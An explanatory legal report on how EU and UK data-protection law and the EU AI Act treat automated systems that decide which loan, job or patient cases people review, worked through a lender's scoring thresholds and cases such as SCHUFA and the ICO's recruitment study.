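# Human-oversight law and AI systems that decide which cases people review

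## How an AI system comes to choose the cases people review, and which laws apply

Banks, hospitals, tax offices and employers often receive more cases than their staff can read, and many of them let software sort the cases first. A program scores each loan application, scan, tax return or CV, and the score determines whether and how soon a person looks at it. In *machine triage*, an automated system decides which cases a person reviews and in what order. An *unreviewed case* is one that closes based on the system's output without a person looking at it first.

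The main European rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. Under machine triage, this is true of some decisions but not others, and the system chooses which cases a person reviews. Whether the law permits this depends on how the organisation divides the work.

### Four ways to divide the work

A lender might receive 10,000 applications for personal loans. A statistical model trained on past loans scores each applicant by the estimated probability that they will repay. In data-protection law, such scoring is called *profiling*, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. The lender can use the same scores in very different ways.

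The mildest way for an AI system to choose cases is to reorder the queue. Loan officers still read every file in full before closing it, but the system's score determines which they read first. The order can still matter, because an applicant at the back may lose the house he wanted to buy while he waits. If the staff never reach the end of the queue, the last files go unread, even if the lender's policy is to review every file.

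A more common reason to buy such a system is to reduce the number of applications staff have to read. The lender lets the system decide cases where the model's confidence is high and sends the rest to staff. The system approves 6,000 applications and refuses 2,500 without human review, and sends 1,500 to staff, so 85% of applicants receive a decision that nobody checked.

A cautious lender might automate only approvals. The system approves the same 6,000 applications but cannot refuse any, so loan officers review the other 4,000. This takes far more staff time than reviewing 1,500, but no applicant is refused by a machine alone. Some approved borrowers will still take on debts they cannot repay, and officers may be influenced by knowing that every file they review failed the automatic test.

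At the far end, the system closes every case and staff look only at a sample. This *spot check* is human review of some of the cases that the system would otherwise close alone. Suppose the system decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% wrong, and staff review 200 at random. The sample will contain about 10 of the 500 errors. Staff can correct those, but roughly 490 others will stand. Staff can use a sample of that size to estimate the system's error rate to within about three percentage points, but the check gives any particular applicant very little protection.

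### How a score and two thresholds sort the cases

The split into 6,000, 2,500 and 1,500 requires only a score and two thresholds set by the lender. The score is the estimated probability of repayment, *p*. The system approves files when *p* is above the upper threshold and refuses them when *p* is below the lower one. Staff see the files in between.

Costs can fix where the thresholds lie. Suppose that a bad loan costs the lender £2,000, that turning away a good borrower forfeits £500 of profit, and that a staff review costs £200. Suppose also, generously, that reviewers are always right. Then:

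- automatic approval costs (1 − *p*) × £2,000 on average, which is less than a review once *p* exceeds 0.90;
- automatic refusal costs *p* × £500 on average, which is less than a review once *p* falls under 0.40.

The lender therefore sends staff the files with scores between 0.40 and 0.90 and lets the system close the rest.

When the system refuses someone who would have repaid, this calculation counts the lender's £500 loss but not the applicant's, which may be a car or a home. The thresholds can also change for reasons unrelated to the applicant. If the cost of a review rises to £300, the thresholds become 0.60 and 0.85. The system would then automatically refuse an applicant with a score of 0.50, whose file an officer would have read before the increase.

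Even a confident model makes mistakes. If the 2,500 refused applicants have an average score of 0.20, and the scores are accurate, about 500 of them would have repaid. The lender learns of mistaken approvals when borrowers miss payments, but it cannot find out which refusals were mistaken because it never lends to those applicants. This is one practical reason to care whether a person reviews applications before they are refused.

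The other arrangements vary the same design. If the lender drops the lower threshold to zero, the system can only approve. If it merges the two thresholds into one, no uncertain band remains and spot checks are the only human review left.

### The laws and their dates

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses this issue by regulating decisions about individuals. Privacy Track's glossary entry *Automated Individual Decision-Making* summarises Article 22 as a general right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The article applies when a decision about a person is *solely automated*, meaning that it involves no meaningful human involvement, and has a *significant effect*, shorthand for the GDPR's "legal effects" or effects that "similarly significantly" affect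 the person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine on Uber.

*Meaningful human involvement* means that a person with authority and competence weighs the case before the decision applies and can change that decision. *Human intervention* is a person's review of an automated decision after it is made, at the request of the person affected. The 1,500 applicants in the uncertain band get involvement if the lender's officers do their job properly, while any of the 2,500 refused applicants who complains gets intervention at best.

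Some organisations misjudge which of the two they offer. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), studied automated recruitment tools in its *Recruitment Rewired* report. According to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026), many employers that claimed human review carried it out inconsistently or superficially. Applicants did not know that automated decisions were part of the process.

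The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D (Rijo, 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act*). The new articles broadly allow solely automated decisions with significant effects, subject to safeguards, whereas Article 22 prohibited them with exceptions. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (Inside Privacy, 2026) quotes the ICO's description of the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter limits remain for *special category data*, such as health data, which the GDPR protects most strictly. The change is not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*), so a UK applicant can rely on the old Article 22 only if the system refused them before 5 February 2026.

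The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system itself. Its strictest requirements apply to *high-risk AI systems*, meaning those in the Act's listed uses or in regulated products. The listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, which covers the lender's model. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it professionally. If the lender buys its model from a software company, that company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system for *human oversight*, so that people can monitor, interpret, override and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

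| Law | What it regulates | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Controllers: organisations that determine why and how to process personal data | Since 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same decisions, under more permissive terms | Controllers under UK law, including some with no UK presence | Since 5 February 2026 |
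| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Design of high-risk AI systems for human oversight | Providers | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses; from 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26 (EU) | Use of high-risk AI systems, including who oversees them | Deployers | The same two dates |
| Medical rules | Safety of medical software; which tasks need a clinician | Manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians | Dates differ by rule and country |
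| Financial rules | Credit decisions; checks for money laundering | Lenders, banks, other financial firms | Dates differ by rule and country |

In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Until December 2027, an EU lender that uses AI to sort applications is subject mainly to Article 22 and financial law. After that, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply too. Complying with one will not prove compliance with the other, because a system can have an excellent stop button and still refuse 2,500 people without anyone opening their files.

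British lenders have no equivalent domestic statute to prepare for, because the government's long-promised AI Bill "has not appeared", in the words of Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026). More therefore depends on Articles 22A to 22D. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) stresses that these rules bind whoever uses the output to make a decision about a person, regardless of who built the tool. They also cover foreign firms that offer AI-enabled goods or services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour. The law firm lists customer-service triage tools and healthcare systems that prioritise or flag patients among the affected uses. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

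### How much weight each text carries

Much of the advice that organisations receive about human review comes from texts that are not law. Statutes and EU regulations such as the GDPR and the AI Act, by contrast, bind everyone within their scope, and courts decide what they mean. When the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets Article 22 of the GDPR, every national court in the EU must follow its interpretation. British courts may take into account the rulings it has given since the end of 2020 but need not follow them, and the new wording of Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR makes some of those rulings less relevant.

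A regulator's guidance has less authority than the law itself. It explains how the regulator interprets the law and is likely to enforce it, but a court may disagree. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, explains that the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. A lender that ignores a "must" is probably breaking the law, while a "could" is optional. Guidance still matters in practice because the ICO has undertaken, in a statement quoted in Mondaq's *ICO issues guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act*, to look at the guidance available at the time of an alleged breach when it considers action under the new provisions.

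UK statute includes the absence of "meaningful human involvement" in its definition of a solely automated decision. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR does not contain that phrase, so the requirement that involvement be meaningful depends on how regulators and courts interpret the word "solely".

Official summaries deserve some caution for the same reason. The European Commission's web page *Article 14*, which reproduces that article of the AI Act, opens with a summary in which humans "must be able to" monitor, interpret and override the system. The article itself requires the provider to enable them to do so "as appropriate and proportionate". The Commission notes on the page that its summaries are not legally binding, and a lender in a dispute would be held to the article.

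A *statutory code of practice*, which legislation requires a regulator to write, ranks between ordinary guidance and statute. Arnold & Porter expect the ICO's planned code on AI to have the same standing as its existing codes on children's data and data sharing. Courts must take such a code into account in relevant proceedings, and the ICO must do so when it enforces the law. Breaking the code would not in itself be an offence, but an organisation that departed from it would need to explain why.

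Draft guidance carries the least weight. It indicates what the regulator currently thinks, which may change after consultation.

### Where the ICO's guidance and code stand

The most detailed official text on machine triage in the UK is a draft, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which the regulator published for consultation on 31 March 2026. It covers what counts as a decision, when a decision is significant and when it is solely automated. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), also a draft, lists clarifying these concepts as one purpose of the update. How the law treats the lender's 8,500 unreviewed cases depends on these concepts.

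The ICO has not finalised the guidance. An earlier version of its timetable gave spring 2026 as the date for the final text. The consultation closed on 29 May, and in August Arnold & Porter still expected publication that summer. The ICO's later timetable lists the guidance as being drafted, with the final version due in "Winter 2026". On 13 November 2026, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

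The statutory code is further off. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a code on AI and automated decision-making, but put no new duties on businesses. In October the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Responses are due by 20 November, and the ICO plans to use them in the code. Arnold & Porter do not expect the code to take effect before 2027.

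During this work, on 30 September 2026, a new body called the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions. Its role, responsibilities and powers are the same as the ICO's, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement from DCMS, the responsible government department. The new body still uses the initials ICO.

British law changed in February 2026, but the ICO's last finished guidance predates the change, and the ICO will withdraw it only when the replacement, still a draft, is final. For a lender designing its thresholds now, the draft is the better guide, because it interprets the law in force, while the old guidance covers rules that no longer govern new decisions. But the draft may change. Articles 22A to 22D bind the lender, and where the draft goes beyond their words, it offers only the regulator's provisional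 opinion.

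## Whether sorting a case counts as a decision with significant effects

Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK replacement apply to a "decision" about a person, but neither mentions triage. The lender in the running example could argue that its model only sorts files and makes no decision. On that reading, the rules on automated decisions apply only once a person or a later program closes a file. If the argument fails, they already apply when the score sends one applicant to a loan officer and another to an automatic refusal.

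### The argument, and the objection that sorting is only preparation

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first judgment on Article 22, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have a significant effect. The argument for treating machine triage as a regulated decision follows these conditions closely.

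The argument assumes that sorting a case involves evaluating a person. The lender's scoring does, since it is profiling, but sorting files by date of arrival does not.

The next premise is that the evaluation produces an outcome. The score puts a file in a pile, and the pile determines what happens to the file. The GDPR does not define "decision", but recital 71, part of the explanatory text before the articles, states that a decision "may include a measure". Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, take this as evidence that the legislature did not want "decision" read so formally that only something like an official ruling would count.

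The last premise is that the outcome significantly affects the person. The argument is much stronger for some piles than for others, because an applicant in the refusal pile has lost the loan, while one whose file moves from tenth to fortieth in the queue may never notice.

The main objection is that sorting only prepares for a later decision. Davis and Schwemer quote the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who says that deciding about a person means adopting "a particular attitude, opinion or stance" towards them. Bygrave distinguishes this from the stages that "prepare, support, complement or head off" decision making. On this view, a score is like a clerk's summary attached to a file. That comparison fits a file that goes on to a loan officer, but it fits an unreviewed case poorly, because the sort heads off the officer's decision and the system's stance is the only one taken.

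Davis and Schwemer, writing six months before the Court ruled, also raise an objection to their own position. They imagine a search tool that finds similar past cases for an official who is deciding on a welfare benefit. If the tool's output were a decision, it would always be a solely automated one, since no person produced it. The official's later judgment could then never take the case outside Article 22. This would make the word "solely" redundant, a result courts try to avoid when they interpret statutes. Davis and Schwemer reply that a narrow reading would undermine the article's purpose, because an organisation could escape it by placing a person somewhere in the process, even if that person's involvement changed nothing.

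### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells banks and other firms scores predicting whether a consumer will repay. After SCHUFA sent a bank negative information about a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, the bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The company withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and pointed out that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

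The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score.

SCHUFA had a good version of the preparation argument. It was a separate company, had no contract with OQ and could neither grant nor refuse her a loan. The Court of Justice nevertheless ruled against it, in three steps:

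- The concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, so it meets the condition about automated processing.
- The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", so the score affected the applicant at least significantly.

The Court concluded that establishing a score is itself a decision when the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit. Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies, and the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted whether German credit law provided one.

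The Court supported this reading with a practical argument. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank would have to but generally could not, because it did not know how the score was produced. The Court saw this as a gap in legal protection and a risk that firms would circumvent Article 22.

The judges considered the bank's reliance on the score when they discussed the score's effects, not when they discussed the word "solely". Genicot finds this order curious, but it partly answers the objection about the redundant word. Not every automated output becomes a regulated decision, because a score that a bank weighs lightly among many other factors does not determine the outcome. People's involvement can still take a case outside Article 22 by reducing how much the score matters.

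How strong the reliance must be is less clear, and the Court of Justice gave no percentage. "Draws strongly", "determining role" and "almost all cases" are different standards, since a bank might draw strongly on a score and still depart from it one time in five. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), used a similarly open formula, finding the necessary effect wherever the automated result plays a "maßgebliche Rolle" (a decisive or significant role) in a later decision, including one by a third party who received the credit report.

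*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes from SCHUFA that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise, provided the outcome rests decisively on the earlier automated step. That would cover a loan officer who is free to overrule the score but hardly ever does. This conclusion goes beyond what the Court needed to decide, since the judgment contains no findings about what the bank's staff were free to do. But it fits the Court's method of looking at what happened to applicants with low scores.

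Genicot points out that the same credit score can count as a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion, but not when another uses it as one factor among several. This is awkward because the credit agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it knows how the bank that buys the score will use it. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He also mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used.

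A lender that scores its own applicants has no such difficulty, since it chose the thresholds and knows what follows from each score. But part of the Court's reasoning, which concerned three parties, is weaker here, because responsibility for the decision is not split between two firms when the same firm calculates the score and refuses the loan. The worry about circumvention still applies, because a lender could divide its process into a scoring stage and a lending stage and call the first mere preparation. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads SCHUFA as ruling out this kind of division, whoever carries out the stages. That is the better reading, though SCHUFA did not concern sorting within a single organisation.

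### The lender's piles under the SCHUFA test

The 2,500 applicants whom the lender's system refuses are the easy case. Refusing them is a decision with significant effects, even if the lender calls this sorting. The score doesn't prepare a later decision, because no further step follows it, and the GDPR itself gives automatic refusal of credit as an example.

The system also closes the 6,000 approved files without anyone assessing them. The only difference is that these applicants got what they wanted, which raises a question about the effects of the decision, not about whether one was made.

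By contrast, the sort sends the 1,500 applicants in the uncertain band to an officer. If the officer opens the file, weighs the applicant's circumstances and could decide either way, the score has determined who reads the file but not what happens to the application. The officer's decision is then the one that matters under Article 22. Sending a case to a person who decides it afresh is the use of machine triage that best fits the word "preparation".

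Whether officers decide afresh is a question of fact. Take the cautious lender, which automates only approvals and passes 4,000 files to its officers. Suppose the officers refuse 2,450 of the 2,500 applicants with scores below 0.40, or 98%. That closely resembles the finding about German banks, but it doesn't prove that the officers rely on the score, because many low-scoring applicants have weak applications that an officer would refuse without seeing it. The lender could test for reliance by hiding the score on a few hundred randomly chosen files. If officers refuse 98% of low-scoring applicants when they see the score and 80% when they don't, the score is changing the results, and the lender has a SCHUFA problem even though a person handles every file it refuses.

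The reordered queue fits the test least well, because the score affects when an applicant gets an answer but doesn't directly affect the answer itself. If officers reach every file, the score changes only how long applicants wait. But if the month's lending budget runs out with 800 files unread, the order has decided the result for those 800 people, and the lender can hardly say that the score played no determining role.

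Under the spot-check arrangement, the score determines the outcome of all 10,000 files. Staff read 200 of them, but only after those applicants have received a decision.

### Five complications when a process has several stages

Two years before SCHUFA, Binns and Veale (2021) examined why Article 22 is hard to apply to processes that mix automated and manual stages. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, they work through stylised examples modelled on real systems and identify five complications, all of which the lender's system illustrates.

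1. *Selective automation.* A process can have adequate human input in general and still leave some people without any. Officers read 1,500 files with care, which does nothing for the 2,500 refused applicants, unless the law judges the process as a whole and not person by person.

2. *Locating the decision.* The GDPR does not specify which step is the decision. The lender has several candidates: the meeting at which managers chose the thresholds, the calculation of the score, the assignment to a pile and the letter to the applicant. A person was involved in the first of these and perhaps in none of the others, so the choice of step can determine the legal result.

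3. *Potential or realised effects.* A decision might be significant because of what the system could have done to a person, or only because of what it did. Every applicant ran the risk of an automatic refusal, but only 2,500 received one. If potential effects count, all 10,000 are covered from the start. If only realised effects count, the lender learns who had the protection after the system has finished.

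4. *Foreclosure.* An early automated step can rule out results before any person is involved. A recruiter may choose with complete freedom from a shortlist of 20 candidates, but she cannot choose the candidate whom the software ranked twenty-first and left off. Her judgment is real, and of no use to him.

5. *Distraction by the final step.* Attention to the last decision can hide how earlier steps shaped the choice. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2022, thought this perhaps the most significant of the five. She gives the example of an algorithm that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay. The estimate may inform decisions on insurance, housing or credit, yet it escapes Article 22 because a person makes the final choice.

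Binns and Veale thought that courts and regulators would struggle to find interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent in many realistic settings. SCHUFA has since partly answered their question about where in a process the decision occurs, because it focuses on the step that determines the outcome, even if that step comes early and another firm carries it out. The same reasoning probably covers the candidate left off the shortlist, since the ranking determined that outcome. Hildebrandt's example is now covered too, but only where the human decision-maker relies heavily on the estimate. The judgment offers little help on potential effects, because the applicant had actually been refused a loan.

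British organisations had a comparable test before SCHUFA. In *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR on fairness?*, its guidance on the former UK law, the ICO told them to identify the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the significant effect. Under the new UK wording, a court might not need SCHUFA's reasoning. It could treat the final refusal as the decision and examine whether a person was meaningfully involved in it.

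### When the software only applies a rule that a person has set

The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), defines a decision very broadly, as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", that may influence actions taken or engage a person's rights. Putting a file in the review pile influences what officers do next, so it appears to qualify. This is a lower bar than the determining role required in SCHUFA. The results need not be very different, because UK law also applies its special rules only to decisions with significant effects.

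The ICO makes one exception, for systems that simply apply a rule a person has already set, without evaluating personal information. These systems do not make decisions. The ICO's example is a shop's payment terminal that accepts some cards and rejects others, as the owner decided in advance. It contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software judges a person by analysing their letting history, landlord ratings, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", and then allows or prevents a lease.

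The lender's refusal rule depends on a score that the model produces by evaluating each applicant. This weakens any argument that the exception applies because managers set the lower threshold at 0.40 and the software merely refuses everyone below it. An applicant's score of 0.37, for example, comes from the model alone. The ICO also says that designing or building a system does not amount to meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

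Rules that use no score are harder to place. "Send every application above £20,000 to an officer" resembles the payment-card rule because it concerns the loan, not the borrower. "Refuse everyone under 21" concerns the borrower, but a person wrote it and a computer can apply it without any analysis. In 2019 the Finnish data protection ombudsman examined a rule of this kind at the credit company Svea Ekonomi. According to Mike, the ombudsman found that automatically excluding credit applicants using an age threshold fell within Article 22, and observed that age alone is no indication of solvency or willingness to pay.

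The ICO's exception is therefore an unreliable guide to EU law. Even in the UK, relying on it is safest for rules about the transaction. It is less clear whether the exception covers an age limit, which falls between the payment card and lettings platform examples.

An organisation that misidentifies which step is the decision may also misjudge its effects and the human involvement in it. For this reason, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), another part of the draft, advises organisations to consider all three together. For example, a lender that treats its threshold policy as the decision may conclude that its refusals are not solely automated because managers discussed the policy at length, even though none of them considered the individual applicant.

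### Which outcomes affect a person significantly

The ICO distinguishes legal effects from similarly significant ones. A legal effect changes someone's legal status or rights, as when a system determines a tax bill, a fine or entitlement to a benefit. A similarly significant effect has an equivalent impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. The ICO suggests looking at areas such as money, work, health, education, housing, essential services and reputation. Profiling people to recommend films will usually fall below the threshold, but the same kind of profiling may cross it when a game uses it to keep children playing.

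The lender's 2,500 refusals count as decisions with significant effects, because both the GDPR's recital and the ICO's draft give the automatic refusal of online credit as an example.

Approving an application can have a legal effect, so the law may protect even people who got what they asked for. A loan agreement, for example, legally obliges the borrower to repay, and some borrowers will regret it. The ICO's draft lists "approving or refusing" access to a benefit or licence among legal effects. Its older guidance stated that effects "can be positive or negative", and gave a job offer and an agreed mortgage as examples.

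The UK's separate rules for law enforcement support this reading. Under section 50A of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a decision in that field is significant only if it has an "adverse legal effect" or a "similarly significant adverse effect". Software that automatically drops a suspect from an inquiry would therefore not normally make a significant decision about him. The same 2025 Act introduced both this definition and the general one in the UK GDPR, but Parliament put "adverse" only in the law enforcement definition. A British court would need a strong reason to read the word into the general definition. The cautious lender's approvals-only system therefore probably makes 6,000 significant decisions.

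EU law is a little less certain, because its language versions differ. The English text refers to a decision that "similarly significantly affects" a person, which is neutral between benefit and harm. The German text refers to impairment, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof writes of an "erhebliche Beeinträchtigung" (considerable impairment). All the official versions are equally authoritative. An advantage with no legal effect might therefore fall outside Article 22, but a loan contract would not, because its effects are legal.

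Flagging a person often only directs an official's attention to them. That attention benefits a loan applicant but burdens someone in a fraud inquiry, where the people the system doesn't flag are better off.

A Dutch court considered flags of this kind in a case about SyRI, a government system that combined data from different agencies to find possible welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that campaigners asked the court to treat submitting a risk report as a decision under Article 22. The court agreed that a report significantly affected the person, although it had no legal effect. It left open whether the report met the full definition of an automated decision. Instead, it considered the report's effect when assessing the SyRI law against the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgment is therefore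 good authority that being flagged can significantly affect a person, but it does not establish that flagging someone is a regulated decision.

Not every unfavourable ranking has a significant effect. Mike proposes a distinction between not being selected for a single transaction, which he thinks is not significant enough, and an assessment that changes someone's standing in a system, as flagging, downranking or sanctions can. If a ride-hailing app offers one trip to another driver, the first driver loses a few pounds. If it marks him as a suspected fraudster, he may lose work for months. Mike also argues that many small automated steps can add up to a significant effect. His distinction works well for small, frequent transactions but less well for rare and important ones. If a system passes someone over for a job or a mortgage, she loses something large even if her standing is unchanged.

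The ICO writes that an automatic freeze on a bank account because of possible fraud can be a significant decision, since it affects the customer's finances and may have knock-on effects. A freeze can have these effects even if it is provisional and an analyst will examine it later. If the system freezes an account on Friday and the analyst opens the case on Monday, the customer has gone three days without being able to pay rent or buy food. The analyst's review comes too late to count as meaningful human involvement, because the decision has already taken effect.

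Delay is the only certain effect of reordering a queue, so the ICO's hospital example is the most useful official statement on machine triage. In the example, an algorithm assesses incoming patients on their symptoms, medical history and demographic indicators and places them in categories of urgency, and the hospital triages them accordingly. The ICO classes the risk prediction as profiling, and its use to triage patients without meaningful human involvement as ADM, the ICO's shorthand for solely automated decisions with significant effects. The ICO therefore treats sorting patients by urgency as enough for a significant effect, even though the example mentions no refusal of treatment.

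The ICO gives no minimum wait, and the example will not apply well to other queues. An hour's wait can be dangerous for a patient with a blocked artery. Three extra days will make no difference to most people who want a loan for a new kitchen, but may matter to someone buying a house. The lender often cannot tell from the application forms which applicants a delay would harm.

In such situations, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to every decision unless they are confident that they can accurately identify the people who will be significantly affected. If 50 of the lender's 10,000 applicants would suffer serious harm from a delay and the lender cannot identify them, all 10,000 should have a way to contest their place in the queue. The ICO uses "should" rather than "must", but a lender that ignored the advice would still be taking a legal risk with each of the 50. Applying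 the safeguards to everyone is also a workable response to Binns and Veale's problem of potential and realised effects, because the organisation no longer has to know in advance whom the delay will hurt.

### The Austrian job-seeker case

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed software called AMAS to estimate job seekers' chances on the labour market. The system sorted people but did not itself refuse them anything, and litigation over it lasted more than five years. The estimate was meant to assist staff, so the legal problem resembles that of the lender's officers. If staff withheld training from nearly everyone with a poor estimate, the estimate would play the determining role that mattered in SCHUFA, but if they considered each person afresh, it would be one piece of information among others.

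In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the processing from 1 January 2021, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority's reasons, as summarised in a judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, include the legal basis that Austrian data protection law requires of public bodies, so the dispute concerned that requirement as well as the meaning of "decision". The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, and the German news site Netzpolitik reported that the system could start nationwide the following spring. The authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, and the case later returned to the Federal Administrative Court.

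That court has now annulled the ban for good, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The ruling ends Austria's best-known ban on a sorting system, though it does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU. It came too late for the AMS, which by then had to delete all the data and has abandoned the project.

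## Whether "solely automated" is judged for each person or for the whole process

Suppose the lender's officers read their 1,500 of the 10,000 applications carefully. Whether this affects the legal status of the other 8,500 depends on whether "solely" describes the lender's process as a whole or what happened to each applicant. Binns and Veale raised this problem in 2021 and called it selective automation. Article 22 of the GDPR does not expressly resolve it.

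On the *process reading*, a process with real human review somewhere in it is not solely automated, so none of the 10,000 applicants can rely on the rules about automated decisions. On the *per-person reading*, each applicant's case is judged separately, so an unreviewed case is solely automated even if officers review other cases carefully.

The wording favours the per-person reading, more clearly in the UK than in the EU. The EU's Article 22 gives an individual the right not to be subject to "a decision" of this kind. Under the UK's Article 22A, the test is whether there was meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision", and a significant decision is defined "in relation to a data subject", meaning the person whose data the organisation uses. The lender takes 10,000 decisions, one for each person, and writes a letter about each.

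The ICO does not count design work, such as the managers' choice of thresholds, as involvement, although a defender of the process reading could argue that "the taking of the decision" includes everything that led up to it.

### What each reading does to the lender's figures

The two readings give the same result when people read every file, but very different results when the system closes some files on its own. The table assumes that officers give real consideration to every file they open.

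| Arrangement for 10,000 applications | Files reviewed before the decision applies | Solely automated decisions, per-person reading | Solely automated decisions, process reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered queue, with every file read | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic approvals only | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Automatic approvals and refusals | 1,500 | 8,500 | 0 |
| The same, with a 5% spot check of the 8,500 | 1,925 | 8,075 | 0 |
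| Everything automatic, with 200 files checked afterwards | 0 | 10,000 | 0 if a later sample counts as review, otherwise 10,000 |

In the third arrangement, officers review 15% of cases. A 5% spot check of the remainder adds 425 files. If staff choose them at random, the sample will include about 300 approvals and 125 refusals, leaving 5,700 people approved and 2,375 refused without human review. The sample will contain about 25 of the roughly 500 refused applicants who would have repaid. The other 475 will still be mistakenly refused.

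The figure of 8,075 is correct only if staff check the sample before the lender applies the decisions. If they check it after the letters have gone out, all 8,500 decisions were solely automated when they took effect, even if staff later correct some mistakes.

### The ICO's study of recruitment

*Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's March 2026 study of automated recruitment, provides the most direct official support for the per-person reading. More than 30 employers took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, in what the ICO describes as engagement rather than an audit or investigation. The study looked at how employers organised their hiring, not at what happened to candidates, and it names no employers or tools.

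The study therefore cannot show how common a practice is across the economy. Practice elsewhere may be worse, because employers with something to hide had little reason to volunteer. The evidence also predates the new Articles 22A to 22D, though in the regulator's view they only clarify what it had always required of human involvement.

Most of the employers believed that their tools merely supported decisions. They generally required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and to choose by hand who would go forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the study, concludes that in practice the tools did more than support decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores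 or answers of low-scoring candidates. For those candidates, managers either rubber-stamped the score or did nothing.

The chapter illustrates this with a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can open every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may review some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each candidate.

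The regulator observes that some candidates in an application process may receive meaningful human involvement while others do not. It does not accept the good defence this employer would have if the process were judged as a whole, which is that a trained manager with full access to the files read many of them properly. The case study does not classify the amber rejections, but by the same reasoning, whether each was solely automated would depend on whether the manager had weighed that candidate's answers.

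In a contrasting example, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, and can also consult material such as CVs, before deciding whom to reject. The ICO treats none of those decisions as solely automated. The tool ranks the candidates in both examples, but the result differs because this recruiter also reviews the lowest-ranked candidates.

Reviewing every applicant, down to the bottom of the list, can take a lot of time. The ICO's *Key findings*, another chapter of the study, describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. If all 10,000 qualified and a recruiter spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 833 hours, or 22 working weeks for one person. The chapter reports a tension between efficiency and human involvement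 in each decision, about each candidate and at each stage, which was most noticeable when employers were rejecting people. In a survey that the regulator cites, by the background-checking company Zinc, 37% of 1,000 UK human-resources and recruitment professionals reported that they automated rejections entirely.

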